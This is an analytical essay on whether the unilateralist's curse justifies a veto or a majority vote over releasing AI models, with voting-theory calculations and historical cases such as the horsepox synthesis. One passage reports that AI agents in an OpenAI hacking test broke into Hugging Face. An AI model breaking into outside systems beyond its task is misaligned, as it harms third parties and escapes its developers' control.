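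After a model is withdrawn, an attacker still has any code or instructions it produced, and competitors can still use its answers to train their own models, a technique known as distillation. Amodei believes that distillation on an industrial scale can bring China's best models to within a few months of the American frontier, whereas the open letter defends distillation as an ordinary way to improve a model. If Amodei is right, other developers can copy some of a hosted model's abilities and then publish them. But this happens gradually, and the host can look for suspicious use and block it. Hosted access therefore gives only weak support to a rule under which one refusal is final.

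### Larger training runs

A developer that starts a larger training run has not yet imposed anything on anyone else. It can still stop the run, or finish it and withhold the model. The run affects outsiders only if somebody steals the weights, competitors respond by scaling faster, or the model does harm while still inside the company.

Stealing a model's weights would be as hard to reverse as publishing them, and a thief could remove the safeguards just as easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes security at AI companies as uneven and possibly too weak to stop the best-resourced attackers, and predicts that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Theft is therefore a serious possibility, but nobody can show how often a larger training run would lead to it.

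Competition is easier to observe, but it is hard to show that it caused any particular training run. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, as one would expect if they were racing each other. The timing does not prove that any of them trained a larger model in response to a competitor. Even if one did, the cause would be competitive pressure rather than the unilateralist's curse.

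In July 2026, AI systems did harm without any developer releasing a model. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI responded by pausing training for two weeks and tightening security. The pause shows that a developer can stop training and start again, but it could not undo the break-in.

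The incident is good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but it supports a veto over scaling less strongly. The damage came from a test with inadequate isolation, so a rule on containing tests would have addressed the cause more directly than a vote on the size of a training run. The curse might still apply to the decision to run such a test. If several companies each judge whether their own isolation is good enough, the one that overestimates it by the widest margin is most likely to have an accident.

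Developers' errors may also be larger for training runs than for releases, because there is no finished model to examine. Suppose they are typically twice as large. At least one of five developers who could each act alone would then start a run worth −2 about 58% of the time, compared with 11% for a release worth −2. But a training run's true value depends partly on what the developer does with the model afterwards. Starting the run is much less harmful if the developer would cancel the release after a bad test result.

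The table compares the three steps.

| Premise | Open weights | Hosted access | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors can take the step | Yes, at least eight developers | Yes | Yes, if they can afford it |
| One actor is enough | Yes, unless an equally capable model is already public | Partly, for the users the host admits | Only through theft, competition or harm inside the company |
| Errors are partly independent | Yes, though developers share some tests | Yes, but use can reveal mistakes | Probably, and the errors may be larger |
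| Nobody can undo the step | Yes | No, except for harm done and outputs copied | No, except for theft and harm already done |

### Releases for profit or national advantage

The original argument assumes that every actor wants what is best for everyone, but AI developers have other motives too. Moonshot's licence lets people use and modify Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but a company that sells access to it and earns more than $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Mistral, which raised $3.3 billion in September 2026, presents Large 4 as the flagship of open AI at a time when European customers want models that American export controls cannot reach. The signatories of the July letter ask the United States to lead in open weights, and Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's.

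Developers that keep their weights private also stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Neither side's interest shows that its argument is wrong. The Next Web notes that Amodei had held his view of open weights for years, and Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though their businesses depend on closed models.

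A private motive changes which remedies work. Suppose a release would harm the world by 1 unit, but each of five developers would gain 1 unit from it and adds that gain to its estimate of the effect on everyone else. Each developer then releases half the time, and the chance that at least one releases is about 97%, up from 58% without the private gain. Sharing information no longer helps much. If the developers averaged their estimates and added the same private gain, they would still favour release half the time, whereas five disinterested developers who averaged their estimates would favour it about once in eighty cases.

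Requiring all five to consent would cut the chance of release to about 3%, so a veto can restrain selfish actors even though the curse does not explain their behaviour. But a selfish member can also misuse the veto. Suppose another developer's release would benefit the world by 1 but harm a competitor by 1. An impartial member would wrongly object 16% of the time, and the competitor would object half the time. The unilateralist's curse explains only honest errors, but an approval rule for AI companies also has to deal with conflicts of interest.

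### Where the curse matters most

Few situations in which one person can act alone end in disaster. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often keep the problem under control. He doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because governments negotiate over such decisions and share information in the process. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should normally pass it on for development even if computer modelling suggests possible side effects, because later testing is meant to find them. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless.

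Armstrong thinks the curse deserves most attention in three kinds of case: tail risks, thinly regulated areas and new technologies. A tail risk is a small chance of extreme harm. There is little data on such rare disasters, so people rely on theory and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse stronger. In thinly regulated areas, nobody else is likely to catch an innovator's mistake, as happened when companies added lead to petrol in the 1920s. New technologies seldom have suitable rules from the start, and the danger is greatest when regulators could not fix a problem quickly. In 2016 he named future AI, though not the AI of the time, as an example of all three.

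The most capable open-weight models now fit that description reasonably well. The engineered pandemic Amodei fears is a tail risk. Regulation is also thin. There is no common release standard, and in July 2025 *Beyond the Binary* found no way to verify whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. Publishing a speech model for te reo Māori is just as irreversible, but it carries no comparable risk. Armstrong's conditions therefore support special caution about a small number of highly capable models and give little reason to worry about the rest.

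One of his conclusions does not apply to published model weights. He suggests that smaller companies need to worry less about the curse because governments are more likely to regulate their products successfully after the fact. This works for a product that its maker can change or withdraw. A government can fine a small developer that publishes dangerous weights, but neither can retrieve the copies that others have downloaded.

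His malaria example shows more clearly how the three steps differ. Starting a training run resembles passing on the molecule, because the developer can still test the model and decide against releasing it. Hosting the model for a few selected users resembles a clinical trial, which the developer can stop if something goes wrong. The comparison holds only if the later stages work, and at Hugging Face the testing itself caused the damage. Publishing the weights is like giving everyone the drug and the means to make more of it, because no later stage remains at which anyone could stop its use.

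## Does the argument support a veto or a majority vote?

Bostrom and colleagues do not argue for a veto. Their principle of conformity applies to blocking alone as well as acting alone, and is meant to keep a group from taking either too many steps or too few. Giving every developer a veto would prevent the excess releases, but it would lead to too few if developers kept voting on their own unadjusted estimates.

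Their example of a lone refusal comes from Norse mythology. The goddess of the underworld promised to free the god Baldr if everything in the world shed a tear for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he had to stay. A single refusal can also block a treaty that every signatory must ratify. In a LessWrong post, *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) applies the point to censorship. A reviewer who suppresses a post that all the other reviewers would allow is acting alone, just like an author who publishes something that the rest of the forum considers harmful. One commenter answered that the reviewers could vote instead.

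### Three ways to follow the principle

Actors can share what they know, adjust their own estimates or defer to a group decision. In theory, sharing should be enough, because the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who all know one another's conclusions, cannot disagree. But real developers start from different assumptions, and Bostrom and colleagues note that some philosophers doubt how much we can learn from the theorem about actual disputes. Sharing can also be slow and expensive, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous. For example, if scientists accidentally made HIV spread through the air, they could not ask every expert whether to publish without revealing much of the secret.

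Actors can adjust their own estimates without communicating, whether they are deciding to act or to block. A member with a veto changes the outcome only if everyone else consents, so it should assume they have all consented when it estimates the value of a release. Their consent is evidence that the release is better than the member thought. In the model described earlier, each of four actors who can act alone should proceed only if its estimate is above 1. By symmetry, each of four members who can block should refuse only if its estimate is below −1. A member whose estimate is −0.8 should therefore vote yes, even though that estimate implies the release would do harm.

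If all four members did this, they would block a step worth +1 about 9% of the time, down from 49.9% when each member follows its own estimate. They would also let through a step worth −1 about 6% of the time, which otherwise almost never happens. People who want a veto because it stops nearly every bad release may object to this correction. But a member that refuses whenever its own estimate is negative makes the same mistake as a lone developer that releases whenever its estimate is positive.

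Deferring to the group doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer can keep believing and saying that a release would be beneficial without releasing the model. Letting only the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. A similar rule could settle who may block a release, but nobody is likely to adopt either rule.

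A more practical norm is to defer to existing laws and customs when they already prevent people from acting alone. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help someone make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. The agreement had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped. Existing rules can be biased, however. National laws are also poorly suited to decisions with international effects, because if every developer obeys its own government, the government most favourable to release decides for everyone.

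Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can create one. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed whether it was safe. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed by consensus on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues also propose a norm of holding a majority vote instead and abiding by the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse, an explanation*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends agreeing to this norm before anyone knows which side they will be on.

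If a vote is impossible, an actor can imagine one and proceed only if it expects most others would approve. People often overestimate how many others share their views, so some will guess wrongly. This rule still helps as long as the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic. By the same reasoning, an unusually pessimistic member would refrain from using a veto.

### Five members and four approval rules

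Suppose five members each vote yes if their own estimate is positive. As before, their errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The table shows how often each approval rule lets through a step worth −1 and how often it stops a step worth +1.

| Approval rule | Yes votes needed | Wrong release (V* = −1) | Wrong block (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
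| Majority | 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Supermajority (four-fifths) | 4 | 0.28% | 18.1% |
| All | 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Each member votes wrongly with a probability, p, of about 0.159. A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least three of the five are wrong, which has a probability of:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.031

Requiring unanimity has the same error rates as letting any one member release, except that the rates for releasing a bad model and blocking a good one are swapped. If good and bad proposed releases are equally common, both rules lead to the wrong decision 28.9% of the time, more often than if one member decided alone. The four-fifths rule is wrong 9.2% of the time and a majority vote 3.1%.

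The advantage of a majority vote is clearest when three members vote yes and two vote no. This split happens 15.0% of the time if the step is good but only 2.8% if it is bad. The step was equally likely to be good or bad before the vote, so the odds are now about 5.3 to 1 that it is good. Requiring a fourth yes would still block it, which makes sense only if a wrong release does considerably more harm than a wrong block.

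Premises 1 to 3 of the argument for the asymmetric veto are enough to produce the curse, but they give no reason to fear a wrong release more than a wrong block. On their own, they support a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues also find that a majority vote "does rather well". When they compare strategies for five actors, its expected payoff is close to that of a group that always knows the true value.

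Acting on the average of the five estimates would lower the error rate further, to 1.3%, but the average is easier to distort. If one member reports an estimate of +10 for a step worth −1, the average will almost certainly be positive. In a majority vote, that member has only one vote, and even if it always votes yes, the chance of a wrong release rises only from 3.1% to 12.1%. A member that always votes no raises the chance of a wrong block by the same amount, but under a veto it would stop every release.

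Shared errors would reduce the advantage of a majority vote, and if the members' errors were identical, all four approval rules would give the same result.

### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote among everyone who can take the step and nobody else, though they are not sure this is the right group. The main advantage of choosing this group is that its members are often fairly easy to identify. For open weights, they would be the companies able to publish a near-frontier model.

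One objection to a majority vote among capable actors is that it would exclude the people who have to live with the result. If two of three capable actors favour a step that almost all of the millions of people affected believe is harmful, their majority seems a poor reason to go ahead. Excluding everyone else can also bias the vote, because a company that considered powerful AI too dangerous might never have built any, and would then have no say in what the companies that did should release.

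If the group had nine members instead of five and nothing else changed, a majority vote would be wrong about 0.7% of the time instead of 3.1%. Under a veto, the chance of a wrong block would rise from 57.8% to 78.9%, because any one of the nine could block a release alone. Adding members to make a vote fairer or better informed therefore makes a veto much more obstructive, unless members become more reluctant to use it.

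However, the new members would need to know enough to judge the step. Bostrom and colleagues point out in their 2013 draft that outsiders cannot properly assess a dangerous discovery if they don't know what it is, and that telling them might amount to publishing it. If the experts instead guessed how informed outsiders would vote, they would lose the outsiders' independent judgment, which was the reason for including them.

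There are also reasons to exclude some capable actors. Suppose four of five countries agree to abide by a vote on cooling the planet, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting the fifth country vote seems unfair, since only the other four are giving up some of their freedom to act. Excluding it might also encourage countries to accept the result. A developer would be in the same position if it asked to vote on its competitors' releases but would not submit its own to a vote.

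The 2013 draft also raises the concern, omitted from the published article, that helping powerful groups coordinate may be bad for everyone else. For example, when any one of several mafia bosses can break up a cartel by leaving, society is probably better off if they don't learn to defer to one another. Similarly, an agreement among the largest AI companies about who may publish would give them more power over smaller competitors and the public. This is a reason to include outsiders in the decision, whether it is made by veto or by majority vote.

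### Cases in which acting alone did good

Many people we now admire went against almost everyone around them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people allowed to read them presumably thought leaking them would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed it, he would have kept the papers secret.

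The 2013 draft also included Galileo, who does not appear in the 2016 article. The principle of conformity seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the earth goes round the sun. Bostrom and colleagues admitted that this was embarrassing for their argument. They added in a note that Galileo's case may not fit their theory, because it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good.

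*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs. Its other examples are Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, but they are less damaging to the theory than they look. The curse concerns people who share goals. Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman, who led people out of slavery, did not share goals with their opponents. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could have tried and then abandoned. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack, which if anything supports letting one person stop a dangerous step.

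Bostrom and colleagues give several replies, including that people may remember lone successes better than lone failures, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. Some lone actors also came to doubt their own judgment. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb. He at first resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb and underestimated how likely the United States was to use its own offensively.

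Decisions to hold back leave even less of a record. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) mention stories of researchers who obtained a surprising and possibly dangerous result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published. Nobody can count the disasters that such decisions prevented, if there were any, or the discoveries lost through needless caution, so the gaps in the record do not clearly favour either side.

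Another reply is that the curse may have offset an opposite error. If scholars in past centuries deferred far too much to authority, a tendency to act alone too often would have brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this deference has weakened since the Enlightenment, and that science now rewards originality and being first. The curse may therefore do more harm today.

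*The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good* argues against a general principle of conformity. People still copy those around them, stay loyal to their own group and punish dissenters by denying them money and promotion, so such a principle would hold back progress even more. Freitas-Groff similarly argues in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* that if people already conform by about the right amount without thinking about it, deliberately conforming more would make them conform too much.

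Bostrom and colleagues recognised this danger in 2013, warning that adopting their principle without correcting other biases could be worse than correcting none of them. How strong the opposing pressures are is an empirical question. In the experiments in *It Only Takes One*, participants were reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad result, but overall they still acted alone too often. This suggests that the pressures offset only part of the curse, at least in games and hypothetical decisions.

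The 2013 draft also considers whether humanity was lucky, like a gambler who makes a foolish bet and wins. The many decisions to pursue new ideas might all have depended on whether science and innovation would turn out well. If so, they were a single large bet, and humanity had to be lucky only once rather than thousands of times. On this account, the principle would have been good advice even though people did better without it. The argument is logically sound, but it could be used to defend almost any advice that history seems to contradict.

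Finally, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg, since many people outside the government would have wanted the papers published. This is plausible, but it makes the principle less useful as a guide, because an actor who can choose whose votes to imagine can usually find a group that agrees. The reply works only if there is an independent reason for choosing one electorate over another, and Bostrom and colleagues leave that choice open.

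The historical objection applies to majority votes too, because most of Galileo's contemporaries would have voted against him. The objection is stronger against a veto, which would also have stopped ideas that nearly everyone supported. Even *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good* accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution. It argues that people should justify that caution with specific harms, which for AI would mean showing what a particular model could help someone do.

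### The horsepox experiment

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper in which researchers at the University of Alberta described making horsepox virus from DNA they had ordered from a company. Horsepox is harmless to people and had not appeared in nature for decades, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before its eradication in 1980. Critics feared the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox. MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* reports that several of them wrote to urge scientific journals not to publish the paper, but it needed only one willing journal to be published.

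Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred pursues research that should be left alone. Even rare misjudgments would matter, because if each of a hundred scientists independently had a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63%.

Specialists disagreed about the value of the work, as the theory assumes. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the claimed benefits did not justify the potential harm. The main claimed benefit was a safer smallpox vaccine, but Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for it weak and the business case even weaker. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox,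 an orthopoxvirus*, were less worried about misuse. They concluded that such experiments would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit what some malicious actors could do.

The researchers, Noyce and Evans (2018), argue in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that synthetic biology could help produce better vaccines and cancer treatments. They also write that they obtained all the necessary approvals from their institution, informed the World Health Organization, commissioned a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. So they could reasonably claim to have deferred to existing institutions, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but this did not settle the dispute.

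Inglesby responded by calling for stronger oversight and a new norm for experiments that increase the risk of a pandemic. *Risky Business*, a statement from the American security organisation NTI, says that US policy on research open to misuse would probably not have covered the work even if it had been done in the US with federal money, because horsepox was not on the policy's list. NTI wanted people to discuss such experiments before researchers carried them out.

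An earlier discussion could have examined the case for the vaccine before anyone made the virus. KPBS (2018) reported that Seth Lederman, a pharmaceutical executive, wanted horsepox because it might lead to a safer vaccine. Noyce and Evans add that making the virus from DNA left them freer to develop it commercially. Koblentz's critique of these reasons appeared in March 2018, two months after the paper and too late to affect the decision to publish. Two years later, in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, Koblentz (2020) complained that hardly anyone seemed to care that a company had deliberately made such a virus.

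A veto for every qualified critic would have stopped publication of the horsepox paper, and probably also of a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers reported that a genetically altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Some specialists thought the mousepox information could only endanger the public. Others, according to the article on biological information hazards by Lewis and colleagues, thought it helped the public by showing that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

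The same article describes a case in which caution probably did harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make a weapon. This also severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, their tests contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins did not work.

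## How costly must a wrong release be before one objection should stop it?

When a wrong release and a wrong block do equal harm, a majority vote is the best of the four approval rules for five members with independent errors. As the stakes ratio R rises, the group should require more yes votes, until one objection is enough to stop a release. How high R has to be depends on why the members disagree. If five members want the same thing and differ only in their estimates, R has to be about 149, provided their errors are independent. If they disagree because the release would benefit some of them and harm others, R has to be 4.

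### Setting the votes against the stakes

Suppose a release is either good or bad, and wrongly releasing a model does R times as much harm as wrongly blocking it. If the group thinks the release is good with probability g, the expected harm is (1 − g) × R from releasing the model and g from blocking it, counting the harm of a wrong block as 1. Releasing is better when g / (1 − g), the odds that the release is good, is greater than R. If R is 20, the group must be more than 95% sure that the release is good.

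Each vote changes those odds. If every member is right with probability p, a yes vote multiplies the odds that the release is good by p / (1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. The group should therefore release the model when:

[p / (1 − p)]^(yes votes − no votes) > R × prior odds that the release is bad

The prior odds are the chance that the release is bad divided by the chance that it is good, before anyone votes.

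Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved a more general version, in which some members may be better judges than others. Each vote has a weight of ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the member's probability of being right. A member who is right 84% of the time has about four times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, and a member who does no better than a coin toss has zero weight. If all members are equally good judges, the best rule is a qualified majority, which requires a fixed number of yes votes, possibly well above half. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, generalised this and several related results.

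Economists have mostly applied this mathematics to companies choosing projects. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares committees with two extreme kinds of organisation. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it, as happens with open weights today. In a hierarchy, it needs approval at every level, so one refusal stops it. As in the unilateralist's curse, the people in the model share objectives but judge projects differently.

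### Five members and twenty

In the earlier examples each member was right 84.1% of the time, so each vote changes the odds by a factor of 5.3. If good and bad releases are equally common, four yes votes and one no vote make the odds 149 to 1 that the release is good, and five yes votes make them 4,194 to 1. These odds determine the best rule for a given R. The table also gives the ranges for members who are right only 60% of the time.

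| Best rule for five members | R if each is right 84.1% of the time | R if each is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 to 5.3 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Four of five | 5.3 to 149 | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| All five | 149 to 4,194 | 3.4 to 7.6 |
| No release, whatever the votes | above 4,194 | above 7.6 |

In the last row, a wrong release is so costly that even five yes votes leave too much doubt, and the group should refuse without voting. One of Nitzan and Paroush's corollaries is that there is no point in consulting advisers when the prior odds and the stakes together outweigh everything the advisers could say. A veto is therefore best only within a range of stakes, and above that range it is too permissive.

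Lowering the members' accuracy from 84.1% to 60% brings the lower end of the range down from 149 to 3.4, which makes a veto much easier to defend. But it also makes the range much narrower, with the top falling from 28 times the bottom to only 2.25 times. Someone who argues for a veto because developers are poor judges of danger has to explain why a unanimous yes from five poor judges should be enough to allow a release.

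In a larger group, one objection counts for less. The formula uses the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes, not the share of members who vote yes. If R is 20, a group of five needs four yes votes, or 80%. A group of twenty needs only eleven, or 55%, because eleven yes votes and nine no votes make the odds 28 to 1. Among twenty members, one objection should stop a release only if R exceeds 5.3^18, or about 10^13. Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that the best rule moves closer to a majority as a committee grows, provided its members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one.

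In *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Koh (2005) considers organisations that consult reviewers one at a time and pay for each review. After each review, the organisation should accept the project if it has enough approvals, reject it if it has too few, and otherwise ask another reviewer. Koh finds that requiring everyone's approval is best only when the group is just large enough for its unanimous approval to justify going ahead. The result is similar when reviewers vote simultaneously. If R is 1,000, a group of five or six should require unanimity, but a group of seven should release a model that six members support.

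### Prior odds and shared mistakes

The table assumes that good and bad releases are equally common. If nine out of ten proposed releases were bad, the prior odds of harm would be 9 to 1, and every figure in the table would be nine times smaller. One objection among five would then be enough to stop a release once R exceeded about 17. If only one in ten were bad, R would have to exceed about 1,340. A supermajority can therefore make sense even when both errors are equally harmful. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984), also by Nitzan and Paroush, derives the size of the best majority from how strongly the group favours the status quo beforehand, how able its members are and how many it has.

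Past releases are of limited help in choosing the prior. Most did little visible harm, but a veto would matter most for models more capable than any already public, and the record of weaker models is weak evidence of how much harm those would do.

Correlated errors make a bigger difference. Suppose the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in an earlier example. Each member is still right 84.1% of the time, and the true value of a release is either +1 or −1. With four yes votes and one no vote, the odds that the release is good are only about 6.3 to 1, down from 149 to 1, because the four supporters may all be making the same mistake. With five yes votes, the odds are about 39 to 1. A veto is therefore best when R is between about 6 and 39.

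With twenty members, nineteen yes votes and one no vote make the odds about 59 to 1 if the members' mistakes are related, instead of 10^13 to 1. The larger figure is unreliable for judging a real proposal because it assumes that twenty AI developers who read the same research and run similar tests would make completely unrelated mistakes. Even for five developers, a threshold of 6 may be more realistic than 149. This lower threshold is the shared-goal model's best argument for a veto, and it doesn't require assuming that a wrong release does extreme harm.

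### What an objection tells the group

Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, point out that someone who is 99% sure casts the same vote as someone who is 51% sure. They show that a group does better by combining its members' probabilities than by counting their votes, assuming that each member has independent information. Suppose four developers each think there is a 60% chance that a release is good, while a fifth has found a way to make the model design a pathogen and is 99% sure that the release is bad. With even prior odds, the combined odds are almost 20 to 1 that the release is bad, so the fifth developer should prevail even if R is 1.

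But this is a reason to look at the evidence behind an objection, not to let every objection prevail. If the fifth developer were only 60% sure that the release was bad, the other four would outweigh it. Ben-Yashar and Danziger find that even a vote with the best possible weights is as good as pooling probabilities only if each member's probability can take at most two values, or three if members can abstain. A developer with many test results will rarely have so few possible levels of confidence.

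The strength of an objection as evidence also depends on how readily members object. Suppose each of five members refuses only if its estimate is below −1, the threshold that the principle of conformity implies for members with a veto in a group of four. Each would object to a bad release worth −1 half the time, but to a good one worth +1 only 2.3% of the time. One objection is therefore strong evidence that a release is bad, and it should outweigh four yes votes whenever R is above about 0.7. Unanimity is then a better rule than a majority for these members even if the two errors are equally serious. Compared with a majority vote in which everyone follows their own estimate, unanimity among these members would let through a bad release almost exactly as often, but would block a good one 10.9% of the time rather than 3.1%.

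Members who object very readily have the opposite effect. Suppose R is 20 and each member votes yes only if its own evidence makes the odds better than 20 to 1 that the release is good. A yes vote is then very strong evidence that the release is good, while a no vote is only weak evidence against it, so the group should release the model if just two of the five vote yes. A group that tells its members to allow for the stakes and also requires them all to agree counts the same danger twice. Anyone who proposes a veto because a wrong release is so harmful should therefore say whether members should vote on whether the release is probably good or on whether it is worth the risk.

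### When members want different things

Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, also uses the example of cooling the earth with reflective particles, but the members of his group disagree for a different reason. Cutting greenhouse gases is expensive, so countries are tempted to let others pay for it, which economists call free riding. Reflective particles would cost so little, perhaps eight billion dollars a year, that one determined country could impose them on everyone. Weitzman calls this the free-driver problem.

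Countries might want different amounts of cooling even if they all understood the climate perfectly. Bangladesh, threatened by rising seas, might want a great deal, while another country fears a change in its rainfall. If each can act alone and the others cannot reverse what it does, the country that wants the most cooling decides for all of them. This looks like the unilateralist's curse, but it can happen without anyone making a mistake, so better information would not remove the problem.

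Weitzman assumes that every country has a preferred level of cooling and loses something for each unit by which the actual level differs from it. The loss is λ per unit if there is too much cooling and 1 − λ per unit if there is too little. In other words, λ is the cost of overdoing it as a share of the two costs added together:

λ = cost of too much / (cost of too much + cost of too little)

If too much is R times as bad as too little, λ equals R / (1 + R). Weitzman proves that the level with the lowest total loss is the one that wins when a proposal to raise the level needs at least a share λ of the votes and a proposal to lower it needs only a share 1 − λ. When too much and too little are equally bad, λ is one half, and the result is the median voter theorem, which says that majority voting selects what the median voter wants.

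For example, suppose five equally populous countries want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling, and too much is three times as bad as too little, so λ is 3/4. If any country can act alone, the world gets 10 units. Under Weitzman's rule, raising the level takes 75% of the votes and lowering it takes 25%. Four countries (80%) would vote to go from 0 to 1, but only three (60%) would vote to go from 1 to 2. The level then stays at 1, because only one country (20%) would vote to lower it.

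Publishing a model's weights is a yes-or-no decision, while the theorem is about a level that can rise or fall. Weitzman discusses yes-or-no choices only to introduce the idea. But the same comparison of losses works for a release. Suppose a share s of the members would benefit from it and would each lose 1 if the group blocked it. The rest would each lose R if the group released the model. Releasing it does less total harm when:

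s > (1 − s) × R, or equivalently s > R / (1 + R) = λ

The required share of yes votes is the same as in the theorem. R is the ratio of one harmed member's loss to what one other member would gain. A single objection should prevail once R exceeds the number of supporters, because the one member's loss then outweighs all the supporters' gains combined. With four supporters and one opponent, s is 4/5 and R must exceed 4. With nineteen supporters and one opponent, R must exceed 19.

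Weitzman admits that he is stretching the word "supermajority", because his rule requires one only for increases. For geoengineering he proposes a λ of 3/4, which he calls somewhat arbitrary, with votes in proportion to population. It would take three quarters of the votes to increase the cooling but only one quarter to reduce it. He suggests that a more cautious person might prefer 4/5 and a less cautious one 2/3. Under any of these values, one objector among five members with equal votes could not stop an increase, because the other four votes would meet even the 4/5 requirement.

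Requiring fewer votes to restrict AI than to permit it could be useful for some decisions. A quarter of the members could require a developer to withdraw a hosted model, or could lower a limit on the computing power used in training. Open weights cannot be withdrawn once released, so only the higher threshold for approving a release would ever apply to them.

Weitzman calls his proposal almost surely naive, and the theorem depends on the strong assumptions that all voters have the same λ and that their losses rise linearly. If a release would harm one member fifty times as much as it would help each of the others, a single no vote would not show it. The model also leaves out the possibility of members compensating others for their losses with money.

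### Why the two thresholds are so far apart

The table shows how large R must be before a single objection should stop a release. The first three rows use even prior odds.

| Why members disagree | Five members | Twenty members |
|---|---|---|
| Different estimates, 84.1% accuracy, independent errors | 149 | about 10^13 |
| Different estimates, 84.1% accuracy, correlation of 0.5 | 6.3 | 59 |
| Different estimates, 60% accuracy, independent errors | 3.4 | about 1,480 |
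| Different interests | 4 | 19 |

When members share a goal, an objector is acting on a belief about the release, and every yes vote is evidence that the belief is wrong. Independent evidence multiplies, so the case against the objector grows very quickly with each additional supporter. When interests differ, a member objects because the release would harm them, and the others' votes are not evidence against that harm. The others' benefits may still outweigh it, but benefits add rather than multiply. In a group of twenty, the objector's loss need only exceed nineteen times what each of the others gains to outweigh their combined benefits.

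In practice, a group can't tell from the votes alone whether an objection is a claim about the common good or a defense of the objector's own interest. Bostrom and colleagues mention that in 2011 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, and defended the veto on the grounds that the resolution would impede peace talks. The other members' votes could count as evidence against that claim about the common good, but if the veto in fact protected an American interest, their votes were no evidence against it.

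An AI developer that objects to a competitor's release is usually making a claim about what would be good for the world. If the developer fears that the model would help someone start a pandemic, it expects nearly everyone to suffer, including the developers who voted yes. The two sides disagree about the facts, so the higher thresholds apply. The objecting developer may also stand to lose customers, but its competitor may gain them, and few people would want a safety rule to protect a developer's revenue.

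Weitzman's lower thresholds are more relevant to people whom a release would harm while others benefited. A country whose hospitals run old software might suffer most from a model's hacking abilities, while countries with better defences gained from the same model. This would support giving the more exposed countries a larger say in the decision. It is a much weaker argument for giving a veto to the companies that built the models, since those most exposed to the harm would not be among them.

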